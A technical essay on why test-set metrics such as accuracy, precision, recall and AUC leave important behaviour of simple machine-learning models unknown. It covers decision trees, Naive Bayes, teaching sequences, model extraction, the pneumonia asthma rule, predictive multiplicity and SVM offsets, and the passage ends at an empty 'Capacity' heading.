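For any model f, we can construct a second model g that gives the same answer as f on every input the test distribution can produce and the opposite answer on every other input. Both models get the same score on every test set drawn from that distribution, so any guarantee based on test results alone must apply to both. But on inputs the test distribution never produces, f is wrong exactly where g is right. If one is always right there, the other is always wrong, so test results alone guarantee only that accuracy on those inputs is between 0% and 100%.

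We can guarantee a limit on the error rate in the new source if we know how the two sources are related. If every kind of input is at most K times as common in the new source as in the old one, and the correct answers are the same, then the new error rate is at most K times the old rate. For example, a model for reading heart traces might fail on every patient with a pacemaker and succeed on everyone else. If these patients are 0.1% of the test distribution and 10% of the patients at a new clinic, K is 100 and the error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. But we can't determine K from the tests alone, because it also depends on the clinic's patients. If the clinic sees a kind of patient who never appears in the test distribution, no finite K exists.

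Real models also differ, though perhaps less extremely than f and g. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes experiments in which networks with nearly identical test scores varied much more on stress tests. He concludes that good test performance is usually necessary for a model to be useful but often not sufficient.

### What the metrics do establish

Within the test distribution, a test-set metric gives strong guarantees that require no knowledge of how the model works. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 fresh scans and finds it 98% accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the hospital can be 95% confident that the long-run accuracy is between about 96.6% and 99.4%. If it expects 50,000 similar scans a year, it should plan for between about 300 and 1,700 mistakes. This may be enough to decide how many radiologists it needs to check the results, or whether to buy the model.

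The hospital can also test the model without trusting the company that made it. Even if the company keeps the design secret, the hospital can collect and label its own scans and calculate the score. A poor score refutes a claim that the model is accurate on such scans, whatever the company's theory of why it should work.

High accuracy also tells us about individual outputs, because most of them must match the correct answers. Two models that are each right on 99% of yes-or-no questions from the test distribution can disagree on at most 2% of them. Someone who knows the correct answers can therefore predict nearly all of either model's outputs on such questions without examining its internals.

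## What would a complete description of a decision tree or a Naive Bayes classifier look like?

Someone who can look inside a small decision tree can do better than predict nearly all of its outputs. They can list them.

### Listing the leaves of a tree

A lender might use a decision tree to predict whether an applicant will repay. The tree first checks whether the applicant's income is below £30,000. If it is, the tree predicts default for anyone who owes more than £10,000 and repayment for everyone else. Otherwise, it checks whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and predicts default only if they did and their income is below £80,000.

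The end of each path is called a leaf, and this tree has five:

| Leaf | Income | Debt | Missed a payment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under £30,000 | Over £10,000 | Yes or no | Default |
| 2 | Under £30,000 | £10,000 or less | Yes or no | Repay |
| 3 | £30,000 or more | Any | No | Repay |
| 4 | £30,000 to £79,999 | Any | Yes | Default |
| 5 | £80,000 or more | Any | Yes | Repay |

If each applicant is a point whose coordinates are income, debt and missed payments, each comparison cuts the space at right angles to one axis, so the leaves are boxes. Every applicant falls into exactly one box and gets that box's answer, even an applicant with an income of £3 million and debts of £50 million, whom no lender may ever have seen. The five rows therefore give the tree's answer for every possible applicant.

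They also show behaviour that people may not have thought to test. For example, the tree predicts that someone who earns £29,000, owes £5,000 and missed a payment will repay. If that person gets a raise to £31,000, they move from leaf 2 to leaf 4 and the tree predicts default.

A random test set may miss part of the table. Suppose 0.1% of applicants reach leaf 5. The chance that a test set of 1,000 contains none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it contains exactly one is also about 37%, and one applicant is little evidence of the leaf's accuracy. By the rule of three, the lender would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. If a larger tree had fifty leaves this rare, a test set of 1,000 would miss about 18 of them on average.

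Even when every leaf has plenty of test cases, the metrics may not show which tree produced them. Suppose one tree predicts repayment for everyone who has a job, and another predicts repayment for everyone who owns a home. The lender tests both on the same 100 past borrowers:

| Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted | Job tree | Home tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, owns home | 42 | 1 | Repay | Repay |
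| Job, rents | 3 | 4 | Repay | Default |
| No job, owns home | 3 | 4 | Default | Repay |
| No job, rents | 2 | 41 | Default | Default |

Each tree has 45 true positives, 5 false positives, 5 false negatives and 45 true negatives, so both have a precision and recall of 0.90. If each tree gives a score of 0.9 to the people it predicts will repay and 0.1 to the others, the two trees also have the same ROC curve, Brier score and calibration. They make different predictions for only 14 of the 100 borrowers. But anyone who read the two rules would see that, in a city where 60% of applicants have jobs and rent their homes, the trees would make different predictions for at least 60% of applicants.

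### Naive Bayes as a sum of weights

A Naive Bayes classifier has no leaves to list, but for yes-or-no features its complete description is a short formula. Take a spam filter that checks whether a message contains each of n words. Let xᵢ be 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. Let π be the share of all mail that is spam, pᵢ the share of spam that contains word i, and qᵢ the share of ordinary mail that contains it. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a message is spam:

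P(spam | x) / P(ordinary | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | spam) / P(x | ordinary)].

The difficulty is P(x | spam), the probability that a spam message contains exactly this combination of words. With 20 words there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and most of them may never occur in the training data. Naive Bayes avoids the problem by assuming that words occur independently within each class. If we know that a message is spam, learning that it contains "free" should then tell us nothing about whether it also contains "offer". Under this assumption, P(x | spam) is a product with one factor for each word: pᵢ if the word is present and 1 − pᵢ if it is absent. The same holds for ordinary mail with qᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

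ln(odds of spam) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where

- wᵢ = ln[pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ))]
- b = ln[π / (1 − π)] + Σ ln[(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ)]

The filter answers "spam" when the total is above 0, which means the estimated probability of spam is above one half. Training on 20 words produces 41 percentages, but they affect the output only through one constant and 20 weights. These 21 numbers determine the answer for all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

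Here is a filter with three words, for a mailbox in which half the mail is spam:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of ordinary mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 10% | +1.79 |
| invoice | 20% | 10% | +0.81 |
| meeting | 10% | 25% | −1.10 |

The constant is −0.34. With three words there are only eight possible inputs, so we can work out all of them:

| Words present | Total | Probability of spam | Answer |
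|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.34 | 0.42 | Ordinary |
| free | 1.45 | 0.81 | Spam |
| invoice | 0.47 | 0.62 | Spam |
| meeting | −1.44 | 0.19 | Ordinary |
| free, invoice | 2.26 | 0.91 | Spam |
| free, meeting | 0.35 | 0.59 | Spam |
| invoice, meeting | −0.63 | 0.35 | Ordinary |
| free, invoice, meeting | 1.16 | 0.76 | Spam |

The answers follow a simple rule: a message is spam if it contains "free", or if it contains "invoice" but not "meeting".

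The independence assumption is usually false. Suppose the filter had a fourth word, "gratis", that appeared in exactly the same messages as "free". It would get the same weight, so the two words together would multiply the odds of spam by 36, although they are no better evidence than "free" alone, which multiplies the odds by 6. The filter's probabilities would then be too extreme, but the formula would still describe its outputs exactly, so someone who knew the weights could predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

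### How many examples single out one model?

Someone who can't see the weights may still be able to work out the filter's answers from a few examples. Suppose they know that it adds up a constant and three weights, and they see four of its answers:

- A message with none of the words is ordinary, so the constant is negative.
- A message with only "invoice" is spam, so the weight of "invoice" is positive and larger than the constant is negative.
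- A message with "invoice" and "meeting" is ordinary, so the weight of "meeting" is negative.
- A message with "free" and "meeting" is spam, so the weight of "free" is large enough to outweigh both "meeting" and the constant.

We can deduce the other four answers. A message with only "free" must be spam, because removing "meeting" raises a total that was already positive. Adding "invoice" to either message with "free" raises the total further, so those are spam too. A message with only "meeting" must be ordinary, because "meeting" lowers a total that was already negative. If we didn't know that the filter adds up weights, the four examples would leave 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers for the other messages.

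Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call such a list a teaching sequence. It is a list of labelled examples that fits only one member of a known family of models. They imagine a teacher who knows the model and chooses the examples, and a learner who may pick any member of the family that fits them. The teaching dimension of the family is the number of examples that the teacher needs for the hardest member:

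td(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

A teacher needs only two examples to convey a tree with a single question, such as whether income is at least some threshold: one just below the threshold and one at it. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares this with two other ways of finding the threshold. With n random examples, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/n. A learner who chooses the inputs can halve the remaining range each time, so the error shrinks roughly as 1/2ⁿ. If there are 1,000 possible thresholds, ten well-chosen inputs always find the right one.

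Goldman and Kearns worked out the number for several families. In one, each rule requires certain features to be present or absent, like a single path through a tree of yes-or-no questions. If r of the n features matter, the teacher needs the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1 examples. In one case they give, inputs have five features, and the rule requires the first to be absent and the second and fifth to be present. Two positive examples that differ in the third and fourth features show that those two don't matter. Three negative examples, each with one of the other features changed, show that those three do. Five examples therefore determine the answers to all 32 inputs.

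Another family of models uses a grid with d numerical features and labels points inside a box "positive" and points outside it "negative". The teacher needs 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners of the box and, next to each corner, the d neighbouring points just outside the box. With 20 features, that makes 42 examples, however many points the box contains.

But some very simple models are hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a family that contains a model that always answers "yes" and, for each input, another model that answers "no" only to that input. To teach "always yes", the teacher has to show every input, because any input left out could be the one that gets a "no". If "always yes" is removed, one example is enough to teach any of the remaining models.

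Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor (1995), in *On Specifying Boolean Functions by Labelled Examples*, studied this question for linear threshold functions, which answer "yes" when a weighted sum of yes-or-no features reaches a threshold. A Naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no features can produce any of these functions, since suitable percentages can give it any constant and any weights. The specification number of such a function is the smallest number of labelled examples that distinguishes it from every other linear threshold function on the same n features. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, sets out the bounds:

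| | Bound for n features | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Every function | At least n + 1 | At least 21 |
| Average over all functions, proved in 1995 | At most n² | At most 400 |
| Average over all functions, proved in 2026 | At most 2n | At most 40 |

The 1995 paper proved that a nested function of n features needs only n + 1 examples. A nested function adds one feature at a time with "and" or "or" and uses each feature once. The spam filter's rule is nested, so four examples were enough for three words. The 1995 paper also conjectured that no other functions need so few, but *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2017) gave counterexamples for every n from four upwards.

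As Lozin and colleagues also point out, the worst case requires all 2ⁿ inputs. An example is the simplest filter, which labels every message ordinary. For any message, we can build another filter that labels only that message spam. We give a weight of +1 to each word the message contains and −1 to each word it lacks, then set the constant so that only a perfect match brings the total above 0. The two filters differ only on that message, so an observer who hasn't seen the answer for it can't tell them apart. With 20 words, it would therefore take all 1,048,576 answers to establish that a filter never labels a message spam, even for someone who knew that it was a linear threshold function.

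An input is essential to a linear threshold function if changing the function's output on that input alone produces another linear threshold function. Any list of examples that identifies the function must include all its essential inputs. Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992) proved in *On Exact Specification by Examples* that these inputs are also sufficient, so each function has exactly one smallest list. The four messages above are the spam filter's essential inputs. If one of them makes up 0.1% of the mail, a random test set of 1,000 messages again has a 37% chance of missing it.

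Random examples are better suited to the less demanding goal of low average error. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the standard result that linear threshold functions with n numerical features have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of n + 1. This dimension is the largest number of inputs that these functions can label in every possible way, and it largely determines how many random examples a learner needs to reach a low average error. A learner can therefore find a function that agrees with the target on most cases from the distribution without determining the target's outputs on rare cases.

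### Recovering a model from its answers

A teacher has to know the model before choosing the examples. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) considers an outsider who can't see the model but can send it any input. The paper studies online services that charge for each prediction, where a customer might copy a model to avoid paying.

One of their targets was logistic regression, which turns a constant and a weighted sum into a probability with the same formula as Naive Bayes but fits the weights differently. If the service returns a probability p, then ln[p / (1 − p)] equals the constant plus the weights of the features present. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find the constant and the weights of d features. The three-word spam filter would take four queries. For an empty message,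 the filter returns 0.416, so the constant is −0.34. For a message with only "free", it returns 0.810, so the total is 1.45 and the weight of "free" is 1.79. Two more messages give the other weights.

Tramèr and colleagues recovered their logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same class as the originals on every test case and every input in a large uniform sample of the feature space.

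Copying the model took more queries when it returned only a class. An earlier method by Lowd and Meek, which looks for inputs very close to the boundary between the classes, needed about 2,050 queries on average. A second method repeatedly trained a copy and queried the original on the inputs the copy was least certain about. It took 827 queries on average to match the original on more than 99% of the tested inputs.

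Decision trees can't be recovered by solving equations, because their scores jump from one leaf to the next. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the combination of prediction and confidence score to recognise each leaf. Starting from a random input, their program changed one feature at a time until the combination changed, then narrowed down the point at which this happened. It repeated the process from each new leaf. They tried this on public trees from the prediction service BigML, including these four:

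| Tree | Leaves | Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on evenly drawn inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 1,722 | 100% | 100% |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Email spam | 219 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 100% |

The method worked less well when leaves shared the same prediction and confidence score. The steak tree's 193 leaves had only 28 different combinations, so the program missed some of the cuts between them. A second version, which also sent inputs with some features left blank, copied the steak tree perfectly with 4,013 queries and reduced the queries needed for the credit tree to 1,150. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees that return only a class.

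The copy of the spam tree agreed with the original on all the evenly drawn inputs but on only 87.20% of the test emails. This is probably because most evenly drawn inputs land in a few large boxes, while real emails are concentrated in small ones that the program hadn't found. Two models that agree on every input in a sample may still differ on other inputs.

Testers can use chosen inputs in a similar way. In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) search for pairs of inputs that are very close together but get different classes. Their program uses the classifier's answer for each input to help choose the next one. Enough of these pairs trace the border between the classes.

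All these methods keep each answer together with the input that produced it, which precision, recall and the ROC curve do not. Suppose an evaluator tests an unknown three-word filter on the four essential messages, using the answers in the table above as the correct labels. If the filter gets all four right, it must give every answer in the table, because no other linear threshold function fits. If it gets only three right, at least four filters are possible, since changing the answer to any one of the essential messages gives another linear threshold function. The four separate answers would show which message the filter got wrong, but an accuracy of 0.75 doesn't. Even a confusion matrix with one false alarm and no misses leaves at least two possible filters, because two of the essential messages are ordinary. A perfect score is also rare on real data, where the correct labels come from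 what people did and usually don't follow any simple formula exactly.

Knowing the model's family matters as much as choosing the right examples. If the outsider mistakes a tree for a weighted sum, they can solve the equations and still get the wrong model. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying several families in turn and checking each copy on further inputs. This can expose a wrong guess, but it tests only a sample of the possible inputs.

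### When the full list is too long to read

The lender's five-leaf tree is easy to read, but the spam tree that Tramèr and colleagues copied had 219 leaves and paths of up to 29 questions. A person can still follow the rule at each leaf, though seeing how the rules fit together is much harder. The lender's tree penalised some people for a raise, which a reader could find by comparing at most 10 pairs of leaves. A tree with 219 leaves has 23,871 pairs. A computer could check them quickly, but only after someone thought to ask whether a raise could count against an applicant.

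A Naive Bayes filter with 50,000 words has 50,001 numbers, and each weight has a clear meaning on its own. But the filter's answer for a long message may depend on hundreds of small weights, with no shorter explanation than their sum. The weights also don't show which words tend to occur together, so a reader can't use them to tell when the filter is counting the same evidence twice.

It is easy to check whether the three-word filter would let through any message containing "free". The one with the lowest total also contains "meeting" and scores 0.35, so the filter blocks them all. For 50,000 words, the same calculation adds the constant, the weight of "free" and every negative weight. The total will probably be far below 0, which shows that some message containing "free" would get through, but that message might have to include thousands of unrelated words. Whether a message that someone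 would actually send could get through depends on how people write, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

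## Have good scores hidden important behaviour in simple models?

Metrics leave a lot out, and this matters because simple models with good scores have behaved in important ways that people did not expect. In the best-known case, the model was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another set their lead was only about 0.02.

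The researchers also trained a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

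The rule therefore predicted well what happens to asthmatics who get intensive care, but it was a dangerous guide to whether they need it. Suppose 5% of them die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A model that gives them all a risk of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. If the hospital sends them home because of that low risk, five times as many will die.

The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the test set couldn't reveal the problem, and the dangerous model would even have scored better on it than a safer one. In the example, a model that gives asthmatics a risk of 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.048 on them, while one that gives them the safer figure of 0.25 has a worse score of 0.088. Reporting results by group, which works for face recognition, wouldn't have helped either, because the dangerous model's results for asthmatics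 would have looked excellent.

Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They assumed the neural networks had learned it too. They knew ways to fix that, such as removing the asthma feature, but worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower AUC.

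Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and described each of them with 46 features. They trained several models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | How it works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted features | 0.843 |
| Random forest | Combines many decision trees | 0.846 |
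| LogitBoost | Builds models in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones | 0.849 |
| Generalised additive model | Adds up one curve per feature | 0.854 |
| The same with pairs | Also adds ten terms for pairs of features | 0.857 |

The most accurate of these models was also readable, because a doctor could see on a graph how each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers of the 1990s had not noticed these two patterns. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led Caruana and colleagues to discover that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

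Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the unedited model as good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care. It needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Its AUC on the hospital's records is the same for both uses.

### Counting the same evidence three times

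The asthma rule came from the data, but a model's formula can also produce surprising behaviour. Naive Bayes counts repeated evidence as if it were new, as in the spam filter with "free" and "gratis". Suppose half of all mail is spam and a cue favours spam by 4 to 1. The probability of spam given the cue is then 4/5, or 80%. If three features all record this cue, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and gives a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%.

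If the model counts every cue three times and the classes are equally common, the log odds of every message triple. The messages stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. The log odds also keep the same sign, so precision and recall at a threshold of one half stay the same. A filter could therefore give a 98.5% probability of spam to messages of which only 80% are spam, and still have the same ROC curve, precision and recall as a filter with accurate probabilities. A developer would have to check calibration to see the difference.

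If the model counts only some of the cues more than once, its answers can change too. Suppose a message contains the 4-to-1 cue and another that favours ordinary mail by 10 to 1. The correct odds of spam are 4 to 10, a probability of 29%. If the model counts the first cue three times, the odds become 64 to 10 and the probability 86%. The effect on the test score depends on how many such messages the test set contains.

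Domingos and Pazzani (1997) studied how often repeated evidence leads to wrong answers in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*. They point out that if the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99, the estimate is terrible but the answer is still the best one. They also work through a case with two equally common classes and three features, one of which is an exact copy of another. Let p be the probability of the positive class given only the copied feature, and q the probability given only the remaining one. Then:

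- The best rule answers "positive" when pq > (1 − p)(1 − q).
- Naive Bayes answers "positive" when p²q > (1 − p)²(1 − q).

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.35, the correct probability is 0.45 but naive Bayes estimates 0.55, so it gives the wrong answer. Such cases are fairly rare. If every combination of p and q were equally common, naive Bayes would disagree with the correct rule just under 10% of the time.

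Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with three more elaborate methods on 28 datasets. Naive Bayes averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 77.2% for a standard decision-tree program, which it beat on 19 of the datasets. The features in many of these datasets depended strongly on one another, but the average strength of the dependence explained only 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's lead over the tree. Good accuracy is therefore little evidence that the independence assumption holds or that the model's probabilities are trustworthy.

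Another example from Domingos and Pazzani shows that naive Bayes can go wrong even after training on every possible input with its correct label. There are 25 yes-or-no features, and the correct answer is "yes" if at least eight are present. Naive Bayes also answers "yes" when only six or seven are present. If all 2²⁵ inputs are equally common, its accuracy and precision are both 98.0% and its recall is 100%. Its score rises with each feature present, so every positive outscores every negative and the AUC is 1. But only 2.2% of the inputs are negative, and the model gets 91% of those wrong. The full confusion matrix would show this, but someone who saw only the precision, recall and AUC would have little reason to suspect it. Domingos and Pazzani fix the problem by adding a constant to the score of one class, which is equivalent to moving the threshold.

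### Which of the equally good models?

Besides their small example with 100 cases, Marx and colleagues measured predictive multiplicity in eight real datasets about people in the US criminal justice system. Most of the datasets record whether someone was rearrested, and one records whether they failed to appear in court. Each dataset has between 5,380 and 114,522 cases and 18 to 22 features.

For each dataset, Marx and colleagues searched for the linear classifier with the lowest training error, then for others whose error was at most one percentage point higher. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people would get a different prediction from at least one of these alternatives. One dataset, from the news organisation ProPublica, covered defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The choice of classifier affected the predictions for 44% of these defendants,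 and a single alternative reversed the predictions for 17% of the defendants.

These are the main weights in the best model for that dataset and in the competitor that disagreed with it most. Each model has its own scale, so only weights in the same column are comparable:

| | Best model | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under | +0.5 | +7.7 |
| Aged 46 or over | −16.4 | −7.8 |
| Female | −16.3 | −7.6 |
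| No priors | −0.2 | −7.8 |
| Two or more priors | +16.4 | +7.4 |
| Five or more priors | +16.6 | +7.8 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.2 | −7.5 |
| Error on test data | 33.4% | 34.5% |

The best model gives almost no weight to whether the charge is a misdemeanour, while the competitor gives it about as much weight as being female. The two models make different predictions for 15.1% of the test cases, although their error rates differ by only 1.1 percentage points. Marx and colleagues also found a model that made the opposite prediction from the best one for one defendant, even though the two had the same training and test error to a tenth of a percentage point.

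The choice of model can affect some groups more than others. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, it affected the predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. If a court ignored the model for everyone whose result depends on this choice, ambiguity would be the share of people left without a prediction, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* points out.

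These models are wrong about a third of the time, so two models with similar error rates can disagree on many predictions. If the best model had an error rate of 2%, a competitor within one percentage point could reverse at most 5% of its predictions, so other simple models may not have this problem on the same scale. The results still show that even when a model is a short weighted sum with nearly the same error on training and test data, the predictions for many people can depend on an arbitrary choice between models.

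Developers may also underestimate the problem if they compare only the models their usual software produces. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regression models with different settings, they found conflicting predictions for only 10% of people in the COMPAS rearrest data, rather than 44%.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) went further in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, listing every near-optimal small decision tree. Each tree's penalty is its training error plus a fixed amount λ per leaf. With λ = 0.01, a tree with five leaves and an error of 30% has a penalty of 0.35. If that were the lowest possible penalty, a tolerance of 10% would admit every tree with a penalty of at most 0.385.

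Even with only ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions along each path, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one. The program TreeFARMS therefore starts from unfinished trees and calculates each one's penalty as if the unfinished parts will make as few errors as possible. If that penalty is still too high, no completed version of the tree can qualify, so the program discards all of those versions at once.

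For the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, about 10¹² trees qualified. On a smaller dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while a method that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees. Most of the trees that the random sampler and other standard methods produced did not qualify.

Two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and make the same prediction for everyone, so a trillion trees have fewer than a trillion distinct behaviours. The trees are also near-optimal on the training data, which does not guarantee similar test scores. But they do differ in which features they rely on. In the COMPAS data, some trees rely heavily on features that count prior offences, while others rely on them much less.

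The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. D'Amour notes that Breiman first used it to argue against drawing conclusions from simple models that fit the data well, but thinks the problem is more pronounced in complex families of models.

### Spam written to get past the filter

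Once early spam filters worked, many of them using naive Bayes, spammers began misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones to get past them. The three-word filter described earlier gives a message with only "invoice" a 62% probability of being spam and blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting", the probability falls to 35% and the message gets through. Adding "meeting" to a message with "free" leaves the probability at 59%, so the filter still blocks it. But if the sender leaves out "meeting" and writes "fr3e" instead of "free", the filter finds none of its three words and lets the message through at 42%.

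A random sample of old mail contains few such messages, because nobody had a reason to write them before the filter existed. The filter could score very well on that sample and still fail against a sender who understood how it worked. The filter's behaviour wouldn't have changed, since the same weights would give the same answer to the same words.

### Were these behaviours found because the models were simple?

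Someone who thinks metrics suffice for simple models could reply that most of these cases support that view. People noticed the asthma rule because they could read it, and anyone who knows the naive Bayes formula can predict that it will count repeated evidence twice. Nobody could read the neural networks in the pneumonia project, so any dangerous patterns in them might have gone unnoticed until patients were harmed.

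The asthma case is a good argument for using simple models in hospitals, but it also shows that the metrics didn't find the problem. In slides from a 2017 talk, Caruana calls the intelligibility of the rules the key to discovering the asthma pattern. The researchers would have learned no more about asthma from the rule learner's test scores alone than they did from the neural networks' scores.

The metrics would have shown the error if the test set had included asthmatics whom hospitals had sent home, so the defender could also blame the data. But collecting such data would usually be unethical, because it would mean withholding care from patients.

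Inspecting a model directly also has limits, even when the model is simple. The rule about asthma stood out only to people who knew that asthma is dangerous, and the patterns for lung disease and chest pain went unrecognised until the later study. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they looked at its predictions for three patients rather than the whole model, and showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk.

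Nobody can discover predictive multiplicity by reading a single model either, however short it is. Marx et al. and Xin et al. had to search whole families of models to find it. The models' simplicity made an exhaustive search possible, but the scores were no more informative.

Once the pneumonia researchers suspected the asthma pattern, they could have tested a neural network for it by changing the asthma entry in patients' records and comparing the predictions. They could have done this without understanding the network's internals, but they had to know which entry to change, which they learned by reading the rules.

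## What changes with kernel methods and shallow networks?

Kernel methods and neural networks have exact formulas that anyone can use to calculate the output for any input. But a reader may learn little from looking at a formula, and these models don't produce a list of rules like the one that revealed the asthma pattern.

### A weighted sum of similarities

A support vector machine scores each new input x by its similarity to stored training examples:

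f(x) = α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + α₂y₂K(x₂, x) + … + b

It answers "positive" when the score is above 0. Each xᵢ is a stored example, yᵢ is +1 if that example is positive and −1 if it is negative, and αᵢ is its weight. K is the kernel, which measures similarity, and b is a constant known as the offset. The most common kernel, according to Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, is the Gaussian:

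K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The similarity is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width parameter γ sets how quickly it falls.

Training finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, with a penalty for examples inside the gap or on the wrong side. Examples well clear of the gap get a weight of 0 and drop out of the sum, and those that remain are called support vectors. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains the representer theorem, under which the sum never needs more than one term per training example, even though the method searches an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

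The formula still tends to get longer as the data grow. In one version of the method, the developer chooses a number ν, and the model keeps at least that fraction of the training examples as support vectors. With ν = 0.1 and 100,000 loan records, it keeps at least 10,000 records. If each record has 20 features, the full description contains at least 200,000 feature values and 10,000 weights. A Naive Bayes classifier with 20 yes-or-no features needs 21 numbers, however many records it was trained on.

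With some kernels, the long sum can be simplified. The linear kernel multiplies the two inputs feature by feature and adds up the results, so the stored examples combine into a single weight for each feature. The 10,000 support vectors then reduce to 20 weights and an offset, the same form as Naive Bayes. The Gaussian kernel doesn't allow this, because it is equivalent to a weighted sum of infinitely many features. Hofmann and colleagues mention methods for finding a shorter formula, but the result is only approximate.

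### An example with two support vectors

Suppose a classifier has one feature and two support vectors, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at +1. Both weights are 1, γ is 1 and the offset is 0.1, so the score is

f(x) = e^(−(x − 1)²) − e^(−(x + 1)²) + 0.1.

| Input | Similarity to +1 | Similarity to −1 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.100 | Positive |
| −3 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.082 | Positive |
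| −2 | 0.000 | 0.368 | −0.268 | Negative |
| −1 | 0.018 | 1.000 | −0.882 | Negative |
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.100 | Positive |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 1.082 | Positive |

Inputs between about −2.52 and −0.07 get the answer "negative". For every input below −2.52, the similarity to −1 is less than 0.1, so the offset outweighs it and the answer is "positive" again.

A test set drawn near the two support vectors would not show this. Suppose half the cases are positive and half are negative, normally distributed around +1 and −1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The classifier's expected accuracy is 99.94%. Only about one negative case in 5 million lies below −2.52, so a test set of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. Changing the offset to −0.1 produces a mirror-image classifier with the same expected accuracy, but the two classifiers give opposite answers to every input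 more than 2.52 away from zero.

The offset of 0.1 is only an illustration, and training on just these two points would give an offset of 0. But Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that, in general, the inputs a Gaussian kernel model classifies as positive lie within a bounded region if and only if the offset is negative. They add that both signs occur in practice, depending on the training data.

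One of their examples is a forensic laboratory that wants to know which of several suspects' cameras took a photograph. The laboratory might train one classifier per camera to answer "positive" if that camera took the photograph. If a classifier has a positive offset, it will attribute any photograph sufficiently unlike the training examples to its own camera, even if the photograph came from a camera the police never examined. Mendes Júnior and colleagues changed the training so that it can force the offset below zero. Anyone who has the classifier's formula can check for the problem by looking at the sign of the offset.

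### Capacity

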